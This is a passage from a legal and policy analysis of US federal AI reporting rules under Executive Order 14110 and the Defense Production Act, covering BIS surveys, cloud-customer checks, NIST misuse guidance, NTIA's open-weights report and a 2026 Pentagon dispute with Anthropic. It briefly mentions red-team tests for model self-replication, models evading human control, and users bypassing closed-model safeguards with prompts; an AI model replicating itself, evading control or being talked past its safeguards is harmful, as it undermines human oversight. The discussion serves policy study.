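The simplest objection is that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, whereas the order addressed a product's dangers and might lead to restrictions on it. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, arguing that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as shaping metal or plastic. They doubt that a court would consider security flaws in a dangerous new technology irrelevant to the act. They also point out that a 2018 section 705 study of suppliers for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, included more than ten pages on the companies' spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

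The reply is strong because section 4.2 restricted nothing. The objection would have been stronger if Commerce had used the reports to forbid a model, since section 705 gives no power to forbid one.

#### There was no emergency

Section 705 does not require a national emergency, though critics also objected that AI was not one. At most, the information has to be relevant to national defense as the act defines it, and the government had already put "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" on its 2022 list of technologies that might be significant to national security.

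The act's declaration of policy also helps, because it calls on departments responsible for defense purchasing to assess industry "under both peacetime and emergency conditions". But when George H. W. Bush signed a reauthorization of the act in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bullock and colleagues note that Bush's statement is not binding, but they take it as a sign that the 2023 order was an unusually aggressive use of the section.

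#### Reporting without end is not a survey

The objection about duration is more serious, because BIS's past surveys were not continuous. BIS proposed quarterly reports, and even a company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more over almost two years, confirming that nothing had changed.

The text of section 705 favors the government on this point. It states that the President's power "includes" industry studies, which implies that the power covers other things, and its main grant allows the President to require reports and record-keeping without setting a time limit. The declaration of policy also states that departments should "continuously assess" industry, but it addresses departments that buy for defense, which is not Commerce's main role.

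Courts have also been tolerant of demands for reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to report to the Federal Trade Commission. It ruled that such a demand is proper if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. BIS's questions about training runs and weights could probably have met that standard. The executive order's request for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks was vaguer and would have been harder to defend.

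BIS seems to have wanted the reporting requirement to resemble its usual industrial base surveys. It began with a mandatory survey in January 2024, and later proposed to put the quarterly reports in its existing regulations on such surveys, calling them an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry". This made the rule look more traditional, but the reporting would still continue indefinitely. Bullock and colleagues considered that duration unusual and saw a potential problem of executive overreach, though they thought the other two objections weak.

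#### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts have applied it to some reporting laws. On 4 September 2024, a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional. The law required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this forced companies to express views on controversial subjects.

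A developer could have argued that its reports were similar to these. Deciding whether a model makes it "substantially" easier to build a weapon involves judgment, and a description of safety measures may amount to an opinion about which risks matter. But California intended to publish the companies' reports, while BIS would have kept the reports it received confidential. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected an investment firm's challenge to confidential reporting, partly because only the agency would see the reports.

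Most of what BIS wanted was also factual, such as where a company kept its model weights or how a model scored on a test. The government routinely requires taxpayers, banks and drug companies to report facts like these. The First Amendment objection therefore seems weak against the basic reports, though a company might have successfully challenged a question that asked it to explain its views on AI risk.

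#### Congress had not spoken

Congress had never passed a law requiring AI developers to report their training runs. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. A challenger could have argued that oversight of the most advanced AI is such a matter and that the Defense Production Act of 1950 does not clearly authorize it.

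The government's best answer is that Congress had granted the authority, in very broad terms, in section 705. The duty was also modest, since BIS expected it to apply to at most 15 companies and complying mainly meant sending in documents. In *West Virginia*, by contrast, the agency had claimed the power to shift the country's electricity generation from one fuel to another.

A license requirement would have been much harder to defend. Bullock and colleagues think a full system for licensing hardware, training and release would almost certainly need new legislation. Some critics disliked the reports mainly as a first step toward licensing, but the DPA could support a reporting requirement without authorizing a licensing system.

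The government's position became a little less secure in June 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. BIS could no longer expect its reading of the DPA to win a close case. The words "in his discretion" would still have helped the government, since they show that Congress meant to leave much to the President's judgment.

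#### No court decided

Nobody had sued over section 4.2 by July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues published their paper, and no court had ruled on it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The companies best placed to sue were the few that had received the confidential survey. Several of them had already promised the White House to share information about risks, and they had little to gain from fighting the survey in public. The states and lobbying groups that objected most loudly did not have to report anything, so they would have struggled to show the injury that federal courts require.

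BIS also never finalized its proposed rule. A final rule would have given challengers a clearer target. A court would probably have upheld a demand for basic facts about very large models. The indefinite duration and the open-ended request for other information were most at risk. But this is a prediction, and no court has approved the use of section 705 for AI.

### Title I and the threat to Anthropic

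In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while Pentagon officials wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either invoke the DPA to compel it or label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products.

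Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the demand. He said the two threats were contradictory because one implied that the company endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. When the deadline came, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth chose to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did not issue an order under the DPA, so it did not have to defend one in court.

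Such an order would have relied on Title I, which is a very different power from section 705.

| Point of comparison | Section 705 | Title I |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can demand | Information, records, inspections and testimony | Priority performance of contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities |
| Main condition | Necessary or appropriate to administer the act | Necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense |
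| Usual purpose | Studying an industry | Getting goods to the military or to disaster victims sooner |
| Connection with AI models | A survey in January 2024 and a proposed reporting rule | A threat in February 2026 |

Title I would cover an order requiring Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude and wanted different terms, and it might also have wanted a version trained to refuse less. The act lets the President impose a contract on any person he finds "capable" of performing it, which could be read to cover both demands. BIS's regulations, however, allow a company to reject a priority order for something it does not supply.

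Bullock and colleagues had examined this point in 2024, about a year and a half before the dispute. They noted that the exception comes from the regulations, not the act, so it may not bind a President who gives the order himself. They also cited James Baker, who wrote in a 2021 paper on the DPA that it was unclear whether Title I can force a business to provide something it does not ordinarily provide. During the pandemic, agencies had used priority orders for their traditional purpose of getting more of a known product. Making a company remove limits from its product would have been a much more aggressive use.

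The 2023 order gave the Pentagon some political help because a Democratic President had officially stated that the DPA could apply to commercial AI models. In 2024, BIS wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that these models were "available to the defense industrial base". This was even more useful, because Pentagon officials could have begun a Title I argument with almost the same sentence.

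Executive Order 14110 gave the Pentagon little legal help. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government question a company about its model, but that does not imply a power to decide how the company sells it. Title I is a separate part of the act that dates from 1950, and it would have been available to the Pentagon even if Biden had never signed the order. BIS had also treated safeguards against misuse as something the government should want, while the Pentagon was objecting to limits that a developer had placed on its own model. Neither the order nor the proposed rule was in force by then, and no court had endorsed the reasoning behind them.

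People who defended the 2023 reports had argued that a broad reading of the act was safe because the reporting duty was light. They had some reason for discomfort after the events of February 2026, which showed how easily another administration could start from an equally broad reading and demand much more.

### Expiry and reauthorization

Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. The last long extension ended on 30 September 2025, and the lapse that followed lasted into November. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's note to clients, said agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress acted, though companies still had to carry out existing ones. If section 4.2 and BIS's quarterly rule had still been in force, the reports for the third quarter of 2025 would probably have come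 due while BIS had no power to demand them.

In November 2025, Congress revived the act until 30 January 2026, and in December the annual defense bill extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending bill then extended it to 11 December 2026. Section 2004 of that bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, changes only the act's expiry date. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September. The refinery funding announced in October relied on this extension.

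Some members of Congress want to rewrite the act at the same time as they renew it. The main proposal is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would extend the act to 30 September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), published in August, describes three changes to the information power:

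- The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The maximum fine for disclosing confidential information would rise by the same amount.
- The President could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information.

These changes would not settle the main question about section 4.2, which is whether the government can demand continuous reports on AI models. The higher fine would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, but that group would study how the technology affects national defense and could not regulate developers.

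The bill would do more to limit a threat like the one against Anthropic. A President could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Pentagon would have to connect its demand to one of these, and a dispute over contract terms would not obviously qualify. Section 705 would still have no such condition, so the government could keep collecting information in ordinary times.

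Other proposals were narrower or followed the same lines. In June 2026 Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed extending the act to 2031 by changing only the date. The House Rules Committee (2026) also received an amendment that would have put an overhaul of the act into the defense bill. Under that amendment, any use of Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market would have been limited to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. As of mid-August, H.R. 7688 had no Senate companion bill. Under the September stopgap, section 705 and Title I were due to expire on 11 December 2026.

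## Collecting reports from developers and cloud providers

The Defense Production Act let Commerce require companies to provide information, and section 4.2(a) of the order specified what Commerce had to request. BIS sent companies one survey and then proposed an ongoing system of quarterly reports. It separately proposed using emergency economic powers to require cloud companies to report on foreign customers. Neither proposal became a final rule.

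### What companies had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register required companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to develop them, to report on:

- **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process against "sophisticated threats", both physically and online.
- **Weights:** who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company guarded them.
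- **Tests:** how finished models had performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

Companies were to follow red-teaming guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until it existed, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
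- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate itself or spread.

These subjects only loosely match the dangers in section 3(k). They omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the evasion of human control. But the item on tools is broad enough to cover nearly anything an AI agent might do, from ordering laboratory supplies to running a machine.

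The interim provision covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model on pathogens could truthfully have reported no results, though officials would at least have learned that it had not run such tests.

The requirement for computing clusters applied to companies, individuals and other organizations. They had to report a large cluster's existence, location and computing power. They did not have to say who was using it, so a cloud company could have reported a data center without mentioning its customers.

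### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. It later described the recipients as companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, but did not name them or say how many there were. SiliconANGLE (2024), drawing on a report in Wired, wrote that the government would learn about projects at OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. BIS did not confirm that any of the three received the survey, though they were obvious candidates.

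Raimondo discussed the survey that day at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. She said companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model, a far broader requirement than the order's threshold. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary of the event, companies would also have to say who owned the data they fed to a model. The order required companies to report who owned the weights but did not mention ownership of the data, so somebody may have confused the two.

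Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said the government had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" reports from developers of the most powerful systems. It did not mention a survey. Some lawyers connected the announcement to the survey only in September, when BIS described the survey in its proposed rule. Mondaq's client note *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* said it "now appears" that the January announcement had referred to the survey.

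Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious aim. He said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Boak added that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard. Without one, two developers could each report that their model had passed a test for biological risks, even if they had asked very different questions.

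In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It named no company and gave no results. At least some developers had therefore answered the main questions, but the public could not tell whether any of them had a model above the threshold. A month earlier, BIS had estimated that the number of companies over its thresholds might be zero.

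BIS did not print the questionnaire with its proposed rule either. The best public clues to its questions come from comments on how to improve the survey, sent to BIS by SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies. SIIA called the general-performance benchmarks the survey collected "imperfect proxies" that companies might game. It wanted BIS to ask whether a company had the right safeguards rather than focus on a "pause" in development or deployment. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators usually advise a company and do not decide whether a model is fit to release.

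SIIA was probably describing the January questionnaire. If so, BIS asked about more than the order listed, since questions about pauses and outside evaluators concern how a company makes decisions. The order's final draft allowed for such questions only indirectly, by requiring companies to describe the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

### A developer's calendar under the proposed rule

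On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports to replace the one-time January survey, which it now called a "pilot survey". Companies that had completed the pilot would have had to report only additions and changes to their answers.

Suppose that Alder, a fictional American developer, decides in March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The run will last from 10 August to 20 September, and Alder will release the model on 1 November. It has no other large runs planned and is not acquiring a cluster. The deadlines below come from the proposed rule in the Federal Register, but the dates on which BIS writes to Alder are invented, because the rule set no deadline for BIS.

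| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April, year 1 | Alder emails BIS a notice of its plans for the next six months, up to 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Alder's answers are due, after 30 days |
| 10 June | BIS tells Alder that its answers are incomplete |
| 24 June | Alder's corrected answers are due, after 14 days |
| 1 July | BIS asks Alder to clarify an answer |
| 8 July | The clarification is due, after 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
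| 15 July | Alder sends its second notice, which still includes the August run |
| 10 August to 20 September | Alder trains the model |
| 15 October | Alder's third notice reports the run it has completed |
| 25 October | BIS sends questions about the finished model |
| 1 November | Alder releases the model |
| 24 November | Alder's answers, including its test results, are due |
| 15 January, year 2, to 15 July, year 3 | Alder sends seven quarterly statements that it has nothing to report |

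BIS would have heard about this run almost four months before it began. But if Alder had made its decision on 20 July, its first notice would not have been due until 15 October, more than three weeks after training ended. A cluster at the order's threshold could train a reportable model in about a month, so a developer could start and finish a run between two notices.

The rule also let Alder release its model before the test results were due. Buchanan had described the aim as having officials see the results of tests on the finished model before the public could use it, but the schedule did not ensure this. Alder might have shared the results sooner, and BIS could have asked about early versions in May.

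Companies that had already reported a model or cluster also could not be sure what to file in later quarters. BIS said in its preamble that a company with nothing new to report could send a simple notification. But the operative text required a notice for "coming into possession" of a large cluster and did not explain what to do in later quarters about a cluster the company still owned. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked BIS to let companies merely confirm that an activity was continuing.

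Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) warned that the government could compel companies that missed these deadlines to produce the information, and could also prosecute them.

### What BIS could have learned

The reports on companies' plans might have been the most useful, because no public source showed which companies intended to train a very large model in the next six months. BIS could also have used the cluster reports to map the country's largest concentrations of AI computing power. That would have helped officials see how quickly the industry was growing and whether it depended on a few sites.

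BIS could have compared developers' answers about security and found weaknesses that no company could see from its own practices alone. For example, it could have noticed if four developers kept their weights on isolated machines and a fifth did not. Officials might also have used the answers to decide where to spend money. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted that the proposal raised the possibility of government funding to stimulate the development of these models.

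The test results were less dependable, because companies chose most of the tests and reported on themselves. The Defense Production Act allows inspections and sworn testimony, but BIS did not make either routine. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* suggested quarterly interviews with employees whom BIS would pick from a company's roster. It also proposed a way for staff to report concerns anonymously, and a statement from each company that no one would be punished under its nondisclosure agreements for doing so. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked for a similar channel and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware.

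Interviews and an anonymous channel would both have made it harder for a company to leave out an embarrassing result. But interviews would have been more intrusive than a questionnaire and harder to reconcile with the government's claim that this was an ordinary industrial survey. An anonymous channel seems the better option because it would have placed little burden on the companies.

Quarterly notices could also delay reports of unexpected abilities. A developer that discovered in November that its model could break into computer networks might not have to report it until January. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from an AI policy think tank, proposed reports outside the regular schedule for this reason. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*, from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, made the same suggestion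 and recommended that BIS base the reporting frequency on how long large training runs usually last.

Even if Alder had reported on time that its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the reporting rule would have given officials no power to delay the release. BIS could have asked more questions, and officials could have tried to persuade Alder to wait or looked for another law that applied. If Alder had then published the weights, nobody could have recalled the copies.

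The warning would still have been useful. With a few weeks' notice of a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, agencies could have started repairing their own systems without Alder's permission, but only if BIS passed the report to people who could use it. IAPS wanted BIS to set criteria for sharing reports, and suggested that it might eventually become a clearing house that sorted them for other bodies. The lack of sharing criteria was one of the more important gaps in the proposal, because BIS had experience with surveys and export controls, but judging a virology test needed other expertise.

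### Burden, confidentiality and security

BIS estimated that the companies covered by its rule would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, the highest number it expected, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person.

Industry groups thought the figure was much too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. It mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected each company to spend. That figure is the smallest possible average, because it divides BIS's total by the largest possible number of companies. With five companies, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

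The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would also have accepted one every six months. CCIA asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30, and argued that frequent reports would overwhelm the bureau too. SIIA warned that too much data could make the reports less valuable. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models so that these models would not fall behind.

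Reporting would have cost little for companies of this size. Even if it took ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, at an assumed $200 an hour, each company would have spent about $670,000 a year, or around 1 percent of the roughly $70 million that a training run at the threshold cost in 2024. The complaint about time was stronger, because the people best able to answer the questions were often busy testing the next model. A longer deadline for routine answers, combined with immediate reports of serious surprises, would have met much of the industry's objection and given BIS better warning.

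Companies had good reason to worry about secrecy, because the reports would have brought together competing firms' training plans and descriptions of how each firm protected its weights, which would interest both rivals and foreign spies. Under the proposed rule, companies would email their quarterly notices and get instructions later on how to submit detailed answers. SIIA objected to email even with encrypted attachments, because companies often send the password in a second message and an intruder in the inbox could read both. It recommended a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses to collect statements from software suppliers.

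The Chamber and CCIA also wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be exempt. The law already protects confidential business information, and BIS had promised confidentiality under section 705, so an explicit exemption would mainly have saved companies from arguing later that their reports were protected. MIRI proposed several levels of confidentiality, which might have let officials share less sensitive findings without exposing a company's security arrangements.

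Some critics objected to the government collecting this information at all. At a U.S. House hearing, one member complained that companies had to hand over "highly sensitive proprietary data". The member also said that developers had to notify the government if they were even considering a new AI system, but the requirement applied only above a threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorize them explicitly.

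### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The proposed quarterly reporting requirement applied to American citizens and residents, American organizations, and individuals located in the United States. A foreign company that rented American computers over the internet could train a large model without having to file a report. BIS's other proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would have closed part of this gap by collecting information from the companies that rented out the computers.

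This proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict dealings with foreign persons after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. In 2015, Barack Obama declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity. On the day he signed Executive Order 14110, Biden reported to Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that he was taking further steps under that emergency.

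The rule began as a measure against hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explained that foreign attackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and quickly move to new ones. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, Trump told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's order added reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which buy computing capacity from American companies and sell it to others.

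#### Identity checks

Each cloud company would have needed a written program for verifying foreign customers, much as banks have. Biden's order listed the minimum records for customers of foreign resellers: name and address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* noted that providers would have to keep records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Providers would also have had to take steps to close the account of a reseller that failed to maintain an identity program.

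When Commerce first asked for advice on customer identity checks in 2021, it received 21 comments. Providers said they usually collected an email address and a payment method. Some commenters predicted that skilled attackers would evade the checks. Others wanted providers to be free to adapt the checks to their own risks, and BIS agreed to let them vary with a company's size and services. It also offered exemptions to providers that followed good practices for deterring abuse.

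BIS gave itself a stronger power over cloud providers than it had over developers. If Commerce found that a foreign person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, it could prohibit providers from giving that person an account or set conditions on one. It could also restrict customers from a foreign jurisdiction where such activity was common. Training a large model was not enough by itself to trigger these restrictions.

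#### Reports on AI training

A cloud company would also have had to report any deal it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with "potential capabilities" that might aid malicious cyber activity. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives BIS's example, in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's computers. The provider would have had to report the deal if the model met the technical conditions.

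BIS left those conditions to later interpretive rules and asked the public to suggest red flags that would create a presumption that a customer was training such a model. Raimondo had said the aim was for American cloud companies to report every large language model that a foreign customer trained on their computers, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*. Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every model that was large enough.

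A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses but usually cannot tell what the resulting model will be able to do. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* pointed out that BIS would have to determine whether a model had the relevant "potential capabilities", and recommended proceeding with only the identity checks for now. BSA, a software trade association, asked for clear definitions and thresholds. It also wanted changes to keep the reports from violating the Stored Communications Act, which limits what service providers can tell the government about their customers.

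CSET's advice was sensible because the identity checks had a clear purpose and providers could start preparing for them, whereas the AI reports depended on a test that BIS had not written. Even a finished rule would have missed foreign developers that trained on their own computers or rented computers from a foreign company with no American supplier.

### The fate of both proposals

BIS had not finalized either rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The quarterly reports therefore never began, and no company had to send a notice on 15 April. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but section 705 and Commerce's delegated power to use it remained in force, so the new administration could have continued the reporting.

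The revocation removed the instructions on AI training and foreign resellers behind the cloud proposal, but not Trump's 2021 order on identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. A later White House notice continued the cyber emergency on which the proposal rested, so the government kept a legal basis for checking foreign customers' identities without a final rule requiring it.

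## Using the category in testing, open-weight and export policy

The reporting rules never took effect, but other federal offices used the order's category in their own work. They began by issuing voluntary guidance on testing and ended, in January 2025, by requiring a license to export model weights. The strictest of these measures relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations rather than the definition in section 3(k).

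### Advice on preventing misuse

The order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, especially dual-use foundation models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up inside NIST after Biden signed the order, took on the work. It issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. Compliance with both was voluntary.

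The second draft quotes most of section 3(k) in a footnote and then shortens "dual-use foundation models" to "foundation models". The draft covers only deliberate misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Such images are not among the order's examples. The draft excludes accidents, so it seems to leave out a model that evades human control on its own.

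The institute set seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify how people might misuse a model, before training it.
2. Plan safeguards to match the abilities the model will probably have.
3. Protect the model from theft, if the risk warrants it.
4. Measure the risk with tests and red-teaming.
5. Decide on release according to how well the safeguards work.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages these risks.

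Suppose Alder, the fictional developer with a large training run in August, had followed this advice. Its staff would first have chosen a "proxy model", an existing model of similar ability, and studied how people had misused it. They would then have written threat profiles, each describing an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, and which of those tasks the model could make easier. For a biological weapon, the model might help someone choose a pathogen but not obtain or spread it. Alder would have estimated the likelihood and severity of each harm, taking into account the tools attackers already had.

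Once training began, Alder would have run cheap automated tests first, then expensive ones if the results were worrying or unclear. Its testers would have tried to get the model's best performance, for example by fine-tuning it, because a determined attacker would do the same. The institute also wanted red teams to be independent of the developer and to know at least as much about the model as an attacker could.

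This advice addressed a weakness in section 4.2, which had required test results before the government had described a good test. But the institute set no passing score, so two companies could have followed every recommendation, found similar dangers and made opposite decisions about release.

The institute's advice on theft was stricter than anything in the reporting rules, though no official could enforce it. The institute advised companies to develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if they had sufficiently reduced the risk of someone stealing it, and to adjust or halt development if that risk grew.

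Industry groups thought the institute was too confident in its first draft. SIIA wanted it to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance, and objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The Center for Data Innovation, in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked the institute to provide a way to report misuse after release and to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context.

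The second draft partly accommodated them. It concedes that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, and it describes what cloud companies, app stores and other groups can do, including reporting misuse. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted more regulation, also praised the changes in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The guidelines are voluntary, which makes it easier to satisfy both sides.

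NIST's other guidance concerned ordinary software security. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) added AI practices to an existing framework for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. Developers were to check training data for tampering, track its origins, and protect model weights from unauthorized access or changes. NIST intended it for companies that build models or build products with them, and for buyers of those products.

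The category made little difference to this second document, because the order asked for advice on both generative AI and dual-use foundation models. A small company with a harmless image generator also needs to know whether someone has tampered with its training data.

### Access to models before release

On 29 August 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

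Government staff could therefore run their own tests, whereas BIS would have read a company's account of the company's own tests. The two institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic applied to "major new models", so nobody had to count operations or decide whether a model met section 3(k). That was convenient for testers, who have to examine a model to learn whether it is dangerous. But the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), and they covered only those two companies. The government probably learned more from a cooperative developer this way than it would have from a quarterly report, but a developer with something to hide could decline to sign.

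### The decision not to restrict open weights

The order also required Commerce to recommend a policy on dual-use foundation models whose weights the public can download. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and reported to the President that July.

Besides the ease of removing safeguards, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) discusses two consequences of publishing weights. The developer cannot take the weights back or see what people do with them. Users can also run the model locally, which protects sensitive data such as a hospital's patient records but hides misuse.

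NTIA's example of lost control was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can shut it down. NTIA called Mixtral a dual-use foundation model, consistent with its loose use of the term. It also treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the order's definition, so on its reading a 12-billion-parameter model was large enough to qualify.

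#### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, smaller models and other existing tools. An open model that can help a novice work out why an experiment failed, which a search engine usually can't, adds more risk than one that only repeats what is already on the web. The comparison includes closed models because users can sometimes bypass their safeguards too, with the right prompts.

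Judging an open model by the risk it adds to existing technology prevents the government from blaming it for dangers that would exist without it. The main weakness of this method is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking unacceptable. Officials could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the technology available in a fixed year, such as the one before the first open model of its kind was released.

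#### Monitoring

NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 did not justify restricting open weights, but did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate either. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Collecting evidence could include compulsory audits and disclosures "if appropriate". To evaluate it, officials would compare risk indicators with thresholds that the government still had to develop. Acting might mean restricting access to models.

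One indicator was how long open models took to match the abilities of the best closed ones. If a closed model became good at breaking into computers, officials could use the delay to repair vulnerable systems or restrict publication of open models. They would have no such warning period if an open model acquired a dangerous ability first. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability.

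People worried about misuse could object that this would be too late, since nobody can recall published weights. Massey (2025), a Marine Corps lawyer, argues in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that open-source foundation models remain a largely unregulated danger. Massey explains that the United States controls foreign access to technology mostly through laws on investments and exports. Those laws depend on a transaction, and a free download doesn't involve one.

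Supporters of open models had less to complain about, because NTIA had recommended no restrictions. They could still object that it had kept restrictions and compulsory audits as options without saying what evidence would trigger them. A start-up building its business on open models had no way to judge how long the policy would last.

NTIA's conclusion was reasonable for 2024, when the best open models were behind the best closed ones. But monitoring needs staff, access to models and agreed thresholds, so the recommendation's value depended on whether the government would fund that work.

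### The security memorandum and the word "frontier"

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the national security memorandum on AI that the order had called for. The memorandum used the order's term when it requested guidance on risks "arising from dual-use foundation models", a passage quoted in a footnote to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft. For testing, it used a newer term, "frontier AI models". The institute had to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two such models within 180 days.

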